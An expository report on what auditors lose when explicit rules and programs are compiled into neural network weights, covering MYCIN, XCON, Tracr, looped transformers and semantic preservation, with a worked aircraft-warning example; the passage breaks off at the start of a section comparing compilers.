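# What Oversight Loses When Symbolic Reasoning Is Compiled into Neural Networks

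## What do auditors do with explicit reasoning, and what does compiling it into a network mean?

Compiling explicit reasoning into weights means translating it into a neural network. The original reasoning, called the source program, may be a set of rules, a piece of software, a table, a plan or a causal model. The translation produces the network's weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. This matters for oversight because auditors of automated systems have traditionally read the source program, followed it through particular cases and proved things about it. They cannot necessarily do the same with a network, even if it gives the same answers.

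The idea of compiling programs into neural networks is older than the current generation of AI. In *Neural Programming Language* (1994), Siegelmann defined a language and showed how to turn any program written in it into a network that computes exactly what the program computes, in the same time. In *A Neural compiler* (1995), Gruau, Ratajszczak and Wiber described working software that turns a Pascal program into a neural network with the same behaviour. They expected "neuro computers" with billions of neurons to need such a tool, much as ordinary computers need compilers.

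### Networks, weights and training

A neural network applies simple arithmetic, in a series of layers, to a list of numbers such as the distance and speed of a nearby aircraft. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias and passes every sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A ReLU layer with weights W and biases b turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b). The next layer does the same to that result with its own weights and biases, and the last layer gives the output, such as a score for each manoeuvre open to a pilot.

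Engineers rarely choose the weights by hand. They start with random ones, run the network on examples and measure its error with a formula called the loss function. The training software uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it a small step in that direction. After many repetitions, the network's outputs come close to those in the examples. Nobody decides what any single weight should stand for. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, call this an indirect style of programming, because people supply the data and the learning procedure determines the function.

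Most language models use a network design called the transformer. The software splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Two kinds of layer then alternate many times. Attention layers mix information between positions in the text, in proportions that the network calculates from the text itself. The other layers process each position's list separately, using weighted sums like those of any other network. Finally, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

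### Six audit tasks

An aircraft warning system might have the rule "warn if another aircraft is within 2 km and closing." A programmer could write it as three lines of code.

```
near    = distance_km <= 2
closing = closing_speed_kmh > 0
warn    = near and closing
```

The closing speed is the rate at which the distance shrinks, so it is negative when the other aircraft is moving away.

An auditor can start by reading the logic to learn what the system takes into account and how. These lines use only a distance and a closing speed. An air-safety specialist would ask at once whether the distance includes vertical separation. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri's survey of methods that learn programs from data, describes interpreting such programs as reading the code step by step with a grasp of the language's basic operations. Learning those operations can take some effort. One program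 in the survey classifies the behaviour of laboratory mice. In plain words, it resembles the aircraft rule: a mouse is sniffing another if the two are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations differ little. The actual program consists of functions with names like DistAffine and fitted constants like .0217, and a reader needs to know what those functions compute to work out the plain version.

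Tracing one run means following a particular case through every intermediate step. If an aircraft is 1.4 km away and closing at 300 km/h, `near` and `closing` are both true, so `warn` is true. Early expert systems could show their users this kind of trace. MYCIN, a medical program, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recount in *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic methods for explaining neural networks.

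Because the rule has clearly separated parts, an auditor can also test one part without the others. Running the second line alone on closing speeds of −50, 0 and 50 should give false, false and true. If the whole system misbehaves, the auditor can use tests like this one to locate the fault.

A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Suppose the system must never warn about an aircraft more than 2 km away. Whenever the distance exceeds 2 km, `near` is false. An "and" with a false part is false, so `warn` is false whatever the closing speed. This short argument covers an unlimited number of cases. Larger programs need automated tools for this, and Chaudhuri notes that the tools tend to be efficient only when a program is small or its structure lets them verify the pieces separately.

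Editing a rule is useful to an auditor when the consequences are predictable. An auditor who changes the 2 in the first line to a 3 can say in advance that outcomes will change for closing aircraft more than 2 km and at most 3 km away, and for no others.

The last task is to justify a decision to the person it affects or to an investigator. For example, an auditor might explain that the warning sounded because the other aircraft was 1.4 km away and approaching, and that it would not have sounded at 2.5 km. The auditor draws on a trace to do this, but also claims that these facts were the real grounds for the decision and that different facts would have changed it. Stan and colleagues connect such records and reasons to legal duties, such as the record-keeping rules of the EU's AI Act, the duty under EU data protection law to provide "meaningful information" about automated decisions, and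 lenders' duty to give reasons for an adverse credit decision.

### Checking and understanding

People call a system auditable in two senses: they can confirm that it meets a stated requirement, or they can understand why it acts as it does. A system can easily have one property without the other. The aircraft rule is about as easy to understand as software gets, yet it would fail a requirement that pilots have 20 seconds to react, because two jets closing at 1,800 km/h cover 2 km in four seconds. Conversely, an engineer might test a sealed warning device on every combination of readings its sensors can report, get the right answer each time, and still have no idea how the device works.

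Proving a property is a form of checking, while reading, tracing and justifying help auditors understand the reasoning. To test a part, auditors must understand the reasoning well enough to know what its parts are. To edit it, they must understand it well enough to find the right place, then check that nothing else has changed.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) mainly emphasises checking systems. Kroll argues that people can always understand a system at a higher level, through its design goals and its inputs, outputs and results, even when the mechanism is obscure. Calling a system inscrutable therefore excuses whoever chose to deploy it. Explanations of individual behaviours risk becoming "just-so" stories, so Kroll would prefer policy to require that developers disclose their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for thinking the system adequate. Aviation gives the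 argument some support, because its systems are complex but still have robust safety guarantees.

One of Kroll's examples suggests a limit to this approach. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes, and Kroll holds that reviewers should reject a model that relies on clothing. Reviewers first have to discover that the model relies on it. They could vary the clothing and see whether the score changes, but only if someone already suspected clothing. Checking works for failures that people have anticipated well enough to write down, and reading the logic is one of the few ways to find the others.

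### Construction and imitation

Many kinds of explicit reasoning can serve as a source program. Rules like the aircraft warning are the simplest. A lookup table stores the correct output for every listed input, such as one entry for each combination of distance and closing speed. A search procedure computes its answer each time by simulating possible moves and comparing the results. Engineers can compile it into a policy network, which maps a situation directly to an action or to probabilities over actions. Language models often write out intermediate steps in text before they answer, and training can move those steps into the model's internal vectors, a practice known as latent reasoning. A causal model represents which quantities influence which others, so its user can calculate the effects of changing one of them.

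Engineers get from the source program to the weights by construction or by imitation. In construction, a fixed procedure calculates the weights from the source program, without training. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that a reader can follow by eye. Its compiler first rewrites a program as a list of elementary instructions, each of which names an operation, two storage slots for its inputs and one for its result. The compiler then turns each instruction into one row in each of a few weight matrices, where a 1 in the fifth place of a row may mean "take the input from slot five". A ten-instruction program that finds a given item in a linked list yields matrices of ten rows. As the network runs, a counter selects the row for the current instruction.

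Construction limits what a programmer can write. The networks of Gruau and colleagues keep a fixed structure while they run, so their memory is fixed. Their compiler cannot handle instructions that request more memory during a run, and a programmer who uses a procedure that calls itself must usually set a maximum call depth beforehand.

Because the compilation procedure is fixed, its designers can prove theorems about it. They want to prove semantic preservation, meaning that the translated program behaves exactly as its source does on every permitted input. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved a result of this kind for Cajal, a deliberately tiny language with true and false values, conditionals and functions. Anyone who knows what a Cajal program evaluates to can predict what the compiled neurons will output.

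Language models have recently begun to do the compiler's job. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write all the weights of a small game-playing network in one reply, without training or running anything. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026), a language model turned plain-language specifications into short Python programs that set the weights. This is still construction in the most important sense, because nobody trains the network. But no general theorem covers what a language model will write, so each network needs its own proof. *Spec2Weights* supplies one for most of its networks.

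In imitation, engineers run the source program on many inputs, record its answers and train a network until its outputs resemble them. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, call this surrogate compilation. They trained a transformer to imitate llvm-mca, a program of about 10,000 lines that predicts how fast a processor will execute a snippet of machine code. They specified that the network should be as fast as possible while deviating from llvm-mca's answers by no more than 10% on average, and the finished network deviated by 9.1%. A low average deviation does not guarantee a small deviation on any particular input. A network trained on a million answers from the aircraft rule might agree with it on almost every input and still give no warning about one aircraft at 1.9 km.

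Engineers can also construct a network and then train it. Bunel and colleagues first construct a network that reproduces the exact steps of a program, then train it to run faster on the inputs it is likely to receive. Once training begins, they require correctness only on those inputs. An auditor therefore needs to know both how engineers first produced the weights and how they last changed them.

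### Why anyone compiles

Compiling a rule as small as the aircraft warning brings little benefit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that for a stand-alone rule, the program itself is simpler. They see a use for constructed networks where an engineer has to ship a network anyway, for example on a chip that runs only neural networks or inside a model that mixes exact and learned parts. *The Neural Compiler* (2026), which presents a tool for turning arithmetic formulas into network modules, similarly concedes that compiling a single equation is no more accurate than programming it by hand.

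Speed is one reason to compile larger programs into networks. The network that Renda and colleagues trained was about 1.6 times as fast as llvm-mca on the same processor, handling 2,820 snippets per second against 1,742. A network can also run on different hardware from the original program, and engineers can bound its running time. The loss of accuracy depends on what the network is compared with. Measured against real processors, llvm-mca was wrong by 25.0% on average and the network by 27.1%. A user who wants timings may accept that difference, but an auditor who has examined llvm-mca line by line has more reason to care about the network's 9.1% error relative to llvm-mca itself.

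Memory can be the deciding factor in small devices. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a table of over 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft computers, and trained a network that needs 2.4 megabytes. Memory can also be saved without a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes how to shrink tables from the same family with decision diagrams, a symbolic format that preserves every entry exactly.

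Another attraction is tolerance of messy input. Stan and colleagues describe the early rule-based systems as transparent but brittle in noisy environments, and some tasks are hard to express as rules at all. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) concerns "fuzzy functions", which people can describe more naturally in words or examples than in code, such as judging whether a radio message sounds urgent. It proposes compiling the description into weights that specialise a small, fixed model. The tolerance seems to come from data, though, not simply from storing a function in weights. When Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write a network for recognising handwritten digits without seeing any images, the results averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same design reached 97%.

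Engineers can keep training a network after compiling it. In 1994, Siegelmann proposed using compiled networks as a starting point for learning. Bunel and colleagues objected that in the early schemes each step of a program depends on a group of neurons with precisely set weights, so training would merely break the program. They designed their own compiler to avoid this problem. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues later found that networks with compiled parts learned faster and from less data, and were easier to debug. Renda and colleagues took a network that imitated llvm-mca, trained it further on timings from a physical processor, and cut the error to as little as half of llvm-mca's.

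That last gain was possible only because the network's outputs stopped matching those of its source program. An auditor who had approved llvm-mca would have approved a program that no longer describes the system in use. Even without further training, the auditor of a compiled network has weights to inspect instead of lines of code. Which of the six tasks can an auditor still do with those weights, how much does that depend on how the weights were produced, and can later work on the network restore what compiling removed?

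## How auditable are explicit rules and programs in practice?

All six audit tasks look easy on the three-line aircraft rule, but the explicit systems that hospitals and companies have used are often much larger, with several authors and frequent changes. To judge what auditors lose with a neural network, we first need to know how well they can carry out the six tasks on systems like these.

### Rules without their reasons

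A Stanford team developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections, and designed it so that doctors could question it. When MYCIN asked for a fact about a patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule one level up in its reasoning. In one session, typing WHY three times led from the patient's general resistance to infection, through immune suppression and steroid treatment, to the question of which bacteria were causing the patient's meningitis.

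Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The students could see each rule but not why it was correct. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. The reason, which MYCIN does not record, is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the child has a life-threatening infection, because the drug's side effects are not life-threatening. Wallis and Shortliffe point to the same gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics without mentioning that they reinforce each other against a dangerous infection.

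Some of what the rules contained was easy to misread. One rule links alcoholism to certain bacteria, but only in patients over 17. The age limit reflects an assumption that children are not alcoholics and keeps the program from asking about drinking when the patient is a child, but it looks like a medical finding. The numbers attached to conclusions, such as 0.4 for *E. coli*, can be mistaken for probabilities. Clancey explains that they generally combine the strength of the evidence with how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

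Even an accurate trace could mislead a student. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. A student who inferred a medical strategy from this order would learn something false.

Clancey's colleagues often called such rules "compiled knowledge". Experienced doctors skip the steps that stay the same from one patient to the next, and many could explain why a rule they followed was correct only slowly and tentatively, or not at all. The written rules therefore left out some of the medical reasoning behind them. Some of the loss that auditors might blame on a neural network can happen when somebody first writes the rules down.

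Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same problem in consulting programs generally. Software can turn code, or a trace of a run, into English that may accurately describe what the program did. But it usually cannot show that what the program did was reasonable, because programmers need that knowledge only while writing the program and it does not appear in the code. Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) presents a system that both creates the consulting program and explains it. According to Wallis and Shortliffe, the system bases its explanations on a record of the decisions made during development. An auditor can therefore look up why a step is there as well as what it does. However, somebody must first state the medical principles in a form that the system can use.

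The recorded reason for a rule shows an auditor what the designers were thinking, but not whether they were right. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, written ten years after the original article, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded justifications as objective documentation that a rule is correct, and preferred to call them design rationales. A design rationale should explain what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. People can produce any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change.

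### Keeping a large rule base editable

Rules are also hard to change safely when the reasons behind them are missing. One MYCIN rule converts the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into scores for four types of meningitis, with a different set of scores for each of five protein ranges. Anyone can edit a number in that table, but Clancey observes that a doctor new to MYCIN would first need an explanation of why the table is correct. When Clancey's team reorganised the rules into a successor, NEOMYCIN, they spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual rules and conditions were for.

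The meaning of terms had also drifted in MYCIN, where "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory sample. The program could still give correct advice because the word only had to connect one rule to another. But a person who edited a rule with one meaning in mind could easily have broken something that relied on the other.

XCON, a rule-based system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure the computers it sold, shows the problem on a commercial scale. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The system performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change.

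An auditor who read all 6,200 rules in January would find about half of that reading out of date by the following January. In response, the company kept explicit rules but designed a more structured rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and wrote XCON's successor in it. XCON's record is evidence that readable rules don't automatically make a system easy to edit. An auditor can predict the effect of changing a 2 to a 3 in the aircraft rule because nothing else depends on that line. When thousands of rules use one another's conclusions, most of the work of predicting a change's effect is finding out what depends on the changed line.

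### Whether readers benefit from readable models

People may fail to use what they can see of a model, even when it is short, stable and completely visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on this question with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula, which added amounts such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Most of the experiments also varied whether the formula used two features of the apartment or eight.

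People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, which is direct evidence that a short explicit rule helps people trace a case. Tracing a case by hand can still be slow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants calculated a model's output for one input and then for an altered version of it. Pilot runs suggested that the survey would take 20 to 30 minutes, and much longer for some people.

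Seeing the formula did not help participants use it well. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, although participants would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. The researchers then included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added the full $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

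Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and the later experiments support this. In the third, participants recorded their own estimate for every apartment before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning and essentially vanished for those told that the layout was unusual. People who saw the full eight-feature formula had done worst in the first two experiments, both at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

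The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and auditors looking for faults might do better. The researchers did something close to an audit when they read the formula, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit the flaw. They remark that detailed debugging would have been more difficult with a model they could not see into. The participants missed the flaw when they used the same few numbers to price apartments.

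### A proof too long to read

Some proofs and programs are fully explicit but too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no version in ordinary mathematical prose because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

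Checking the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof based on four checks. Experts had already examined whether Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, stated the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people confirmed that the proof compiled without errors. Two independent tools found that the theorem at the end of the proof matched Mathlib's statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them checked all of it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

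With this procedure, people have to read only one short statement. The rest is a long series of small steps, each of which a checker can accept or reject using a fixed set of logical rules. Torres notes that these checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Kroll's argument depended on the difference between checking a system and understanding it, and here that difference is about as large as it can be, even without a neural network.

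Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original's length. It also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. An edition of the rewrite meant to be easier to read is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines. Neither edition is yet a substitute for an explanation. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

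A readable account of a proof may not match what the computer checked. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's 2026 result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Someone who studied only the written proof would have examined a different argument from the one the computer accepted.

Mathematics is also a favourable case for checking because its claims can be stated exactly. Experts agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, even without a proof, but "give safe medical advice" has no agreed exact statement. A checker can confirm a proof that somebody has found, but no general method can settle every property of every program.

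### A short rule in production

The best practical argument for explicit code comes from cases where the code stays short. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the better versions. It produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use, and a good rule minimises this stranded capacity.

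The rule scores every suitable machine, and the job goes to the one with the highest score. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and *m* the fraction of its free memory.

```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ. If a job needs half of one machine's free processors and half of its free memory, the score is −3. If it needs half of another machine's free processors but only a tenth of its free memory, the score is −5.8. The scheduler therefore ranks the first machine higher, because the job would use its free processors and memory in equal proportion. A machine on which the job needs only a tenth of each would score higher still, at −2.2, so the rule also favours emptier machines. A reader can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory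 or no processor time, so an auditor would check whether such requests can occur.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make these decisions by trial and error. It chose the explicit rule partly because the rule performed better and partly because engineers can easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy the code.

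This is a useful counterexample to the assumption that readable systems must perform worse. However, it comes from a developer judging its own product, and the advantages the developer lists concern running the system more than auditing it from outside. Developers can make the same choice only if the task is specified precisely enough to code. Python programs that language models generate often fail on loosely specified tasks.

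The scheduler's formula only ranks machines that Google's scheduling software has already found to be available and able to run the job. It therefore cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine, and neither could a neural network in its place. This guarantee doesn't depend on the formula being readable. Engineers can sometimes make a property provable by limiting what a component is allowed to decide, whatever is inside it.

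Readers can see from the rule's four terms what the scheduler prefers, but not why this sum works better than the alternatives. MYCIN's rules had the same weakness, though its team could question the doctors who had written them. AlphaEvolve found the scheduling rule by trying variations, and the case for using it rests on simulations and measurements in Google's data centres.

### Which tasks explicit form secures

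Explicit form by itself guarantees only one of the six tasks, tracing. A computer can record each step of a MYCIN consultation or a Lean proof, and the record will be exact however large the system is. Explicit form almost guarantees testing a part as well. Anyone can run a single rule on chosen inputs, but they need to know the rule's purpose to tell what the answer should be, and MYCIN's age limit shows how easily a reader can mistake that purpose.

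Explicit form makes the other four tasks possible, but whether anyone can do them in practice depends on other conditions. How readable a program is depends on its length and on what the reader is looking for. A proof requires an exact statement of what is to be proved and a person or AI able to find the argument, which can then be checked mechanically. Editing is safe when the program's structure limits how far a change can spread, which became less true of XCON over time. Justifying a decision requires reasons that programmers seldom put in the code, so auditors depend on records like XPLAIN's or on asking the programmers, if they are still available.

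How much auditors can lose through compiling therefore depends on the source program. Replacing the scheduling rule with a network would deprive them of a formula they can work through on paper, while replacing XCON in 1987 would have deprived them of 6,200 exact rules that its own maintainers were finding harder to manage every year.

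## What survives when a program is written directly into weights?

Auditors have the best chance of still being able to do the six tasks when a program is written directly into weights, because a known calculation derives every weight from the source program. The aircraft warning is small enough to compile by hand.

### The aircraft rule as arithmetic

Let *d* be the distance to the other aircraft in kilometres and *c* the closing speed in metres per second. The network needs one number that is 1 when the other aircraft is near and 0 when it is not, and another that is 1 when it is closing and 0 when it is not. Each is one ReLU minus another.

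```
u = ReLU(100(2 − d)) − ReLU(100(2 − d) − 1)
v = ReLU(100c) − ReLU(100c − 1)
warn if ReLU(u + v − 1) > 0.5
```

For an aircraft 1.4 km away and closing at 83 m/s, *u* is 60 − 59 = 1 and *v* is 8,300 − 8,299 = 1. The last line gives ReLU(1) = 1, so the network warns. At 2.5 km, both parts of *u* are ReLUs of negative numbers, so *u* is 0. The last line then gives 0, and the network does not warn.

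Now suppose the aircraft is 1.997 km away and closing at 5 m/s. The rule warns, because 1.997 is less than 2 and 5 is more than 0. In the network, 100(2 − 1.997) is 0.3, so *u* is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. With *v* equal to 1, the last line gives 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the network does not warn.

The mismatch occurs because the rule switches abruptly at 2 km, while a ReLU network's output can only change gradually. As the aircraft approaches, *u* rises from 0 at 2 km to 1 at 1.99 km, so at 1.997 km it is only 0.3. The network therefore misses closing aircraft in the first 5 metres inside the 2 km threshold. Replacing 100 with 10,000 would shrink that gap to 5 centimetres, but no finite value would eliminate it.

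The gap does close if the sensors report only certain values. Suppose they report distances in steps of 10 metres and speeds in steps of 1 cm/s. An engineer can then place the slope between 2.00 km and 2.01 km, where no reading can fall, and the network will agree with the rule on every possible reading. Whether a translation is exact therefore depends on which inputs it has to handle.

Some proofs survive even in the inexact version. The rule never warns about an aircraft more than 2 km away, and neither does the network, because beyond 2 km *u* is 0 and *v* is never more than 1, so the last line always gives 0. The rule also warns about every closing aircraft within 2 km, but the network misses some. An auditor who knew only that the two were "almost identical" could not tell which of these properties still held.

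The rule is also harder to edit. A computer stores 100(2 − d) as a weight of −100 and a bias of 200, and the second half of *u* has the same weight and a bias of 199. The 2 in the rule now determines two biases, neither of which is 2. To extend the warning to 3 km, an engineer has to change them to 300 and 299. If the engineer changes only the first, the network will warn about aircraft 2.5 km away that are flying in the opposite direction.

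### Counting letters with Tracr

To do the same for a transformer, a programmer needs operations that its layers can perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, introduced a language for this purpose, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Some RASP operations change the value at each position of a text separately, as a transformer's position-by-position layers do. Others select positions and combine their values, as attention does. A reader can work out from a RASP program the smallest number of layers a transformer would need to run it.

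*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its main example calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

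Tracr first builds a graph of which variables depend on which others. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the programmer must fix the alphabet and the maximum length of the text beforehand.

Next, Tracr reserves separate places for each variable in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps at each position. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it, and a variable's places stay the same throughout the network. In geometric terms, every variable has its own direction. A variable with a few possible values gets one place for each value, with a 1 in the place for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single place that holds the number. The letter-counting network has 14 places: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`.

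The first line of the program becomes a layer that works as a lookup table at each position. If the place for the letter "x" holds a 1, the layer writes a 1 to the place for `is_x`. For functions of numerical variables, Tracr divides the possible inputs into small ranges and approximates the output for each range.

The other two lines become one attention layer. The layer scores every pair of positions, then converts the scores into proportions with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Tracr sets the weights so that selected pairs score 1 and the rest score 0, then multiplies all scores by 100, so each selected position gets about 10<sup>43</sup> times as much attention as an unselected one. At the third position of "xacx", the layer splits its attention equally among the first three letters, averages their `is_x` values of 1, 0 and 0, and writes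 1/3 to the place for `frac_prevs`.

An auditor who has the source program can do most of the six tasks on this network. Each intermediate value is in a known place, so the auditor can trace the computation by looking up the values. Each operation has its own component, which the auditor can test separately. To edit the program, the auditor can change a line and compile it again.

An auditor without the source program is much worse off, because the weights don't contain the variables' names. Lindner and colleagues can label the 14 places only because they know which program they compiled. They also mention that anyone could hide the structure by rotating the network's coordinates, which would spread each variable over many places without changing the outputs. Compiling a program into weights can produce a legible network, but only if the compiler's designer chooses a legible layout and someone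 keeps a record of what was compiled.

Lindner and colleagues gave up some convenience to keep that layout. RASP lets programmers join selections with "and" or "or", but the researchers proved that a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, generally cannot represent two selections joined by "or". Programmers can work around this limit by merging variables into pairs. Tracr does not do this automatically, partly because each selection would no longer match one attention head.

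A RASP program also reveals little about a network trained for the same task. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of trained transformers and found varying degrees of similarity. The patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

### From single rules to whole computers

Lookup tables grow quickly when a function has several inputs. To recognise 10,000 five-letter words, a network would need a table of almost 12 million entries to cover every combination of letters, but 10,000 rules of the form "if the letters are these, accept" would be enough. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language and compiler that use rules like these. In the compiled network, each rule has its own unit, which is on only when the rule's conditions hold. An auditor can therefore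 see which rules fired during a run, much as MYCIN's users could.

ALTA also supports loops by applying the same layers repeatedly. One program determines whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Once the position on its left has finished, each position combines that result with its own digit. For the input 1, 0, 1, the network finishes after two rounds with the output 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even.

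A transformer whose layers run in a loop can act as a general-purpose computer. Giannou and colleagues (2023) showed how to calculate the weights of a looped transformer that executes one kind of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different instruction if the result is not positive. That instruction alone is enough to write any program. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the idea to 22 kinds of instruction. A compiler turns a program written in a subset of the C language into a list of these instructions and places the list in the network's working memory beside the data. Each pass through the network's eight layers executes one instruction.

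The same weights can run a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions or a simple video game, because they contain the computer and not the program. Auditors can therefore check the weights once, then read each new program as an ordinary list of instructions. The weights are also unusually simple. In a network with about 4.7 million of them, 99.9% are zero and the rest take only 27 different values. Sheneman (2026), in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere*, similarly compiled a Scheme interpreter that runs programs users supply as data.

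In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced that it had built a computer inside a more conventional transformer, one that produces tokens one at a time. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer network that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level language into which programmers can compile C and C++. To add 3 and 5, the network first writes a short WebAssembly program, then writes out each step of running it. It puts 3 and then 5 on a stack and replaces them with 8. Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second and runs of millions of steps, one of which solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

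Accounts differ on whether Percepta trained these weights or constructed them. *Loom*'s project page lists them as "constructed or trained, unspecified", while @austegard.com's blog post about validating Percepta's claims, *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes them as compiled. The confusion comes from Percepta's own post, which says that the model "learns an interpreter" and then, in the next sentence, refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Generating weights from a program is construction, and Percepta's published code supports this reading. The company describes the code as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights", and *mlx-transformer-vm*, an outside developer's adaptation of it, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to be adapted.

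The trace that Percepta's network writes is more trustworthy than an explanation added afterwards, because later steps read their inputs from it. But it is not quite a full record because, according to Tzamos, each step can also look up values that earlier steps left in the attention layers, and these don't appear in the text.

*The Neural Compiler* handles a different kind of source program, the equations of physics and other sciences. A scientist writes an equation in Scheme using any of 51 operations, and the compiler turns it into a module that can be connected to a trainable network. The module is an ordered list of elementary operations, together with the equation's constants, rather than matrices of weights like Tracr's. It is easy to read and trace because it is still a program, although it runs inside neural-network software.

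### When a proof about the source still holds

Programmers already depend on compilers to translate their C programs into machine code, which few people inspect. If the compiler has a bug, anything the programmers proved about the C program may be false of the code that runs.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a C compiler, to remove this doubt. They proved semantic preservation, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof covers every source program whose behaviour the C language defines, so nobody has to repeat it for each new program. It does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as those that read beyond the end of an array.

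The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Let *P* be the source program, *N* the network and *D* the set of permitted inputs. Semantic preservation means that *N*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*. If an auditor has proved that *P* never gives a forbidden output for an input in *D*, then *N* never does either, and the auditor does not need to analyse the weights. If *N* is only close to *P*, the auditor has to check, for each property, whether the difference could matter, as it did for the aircraft at 1.997 km.

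The compilers described so far offer very different grounds for believing that the network matches its source.

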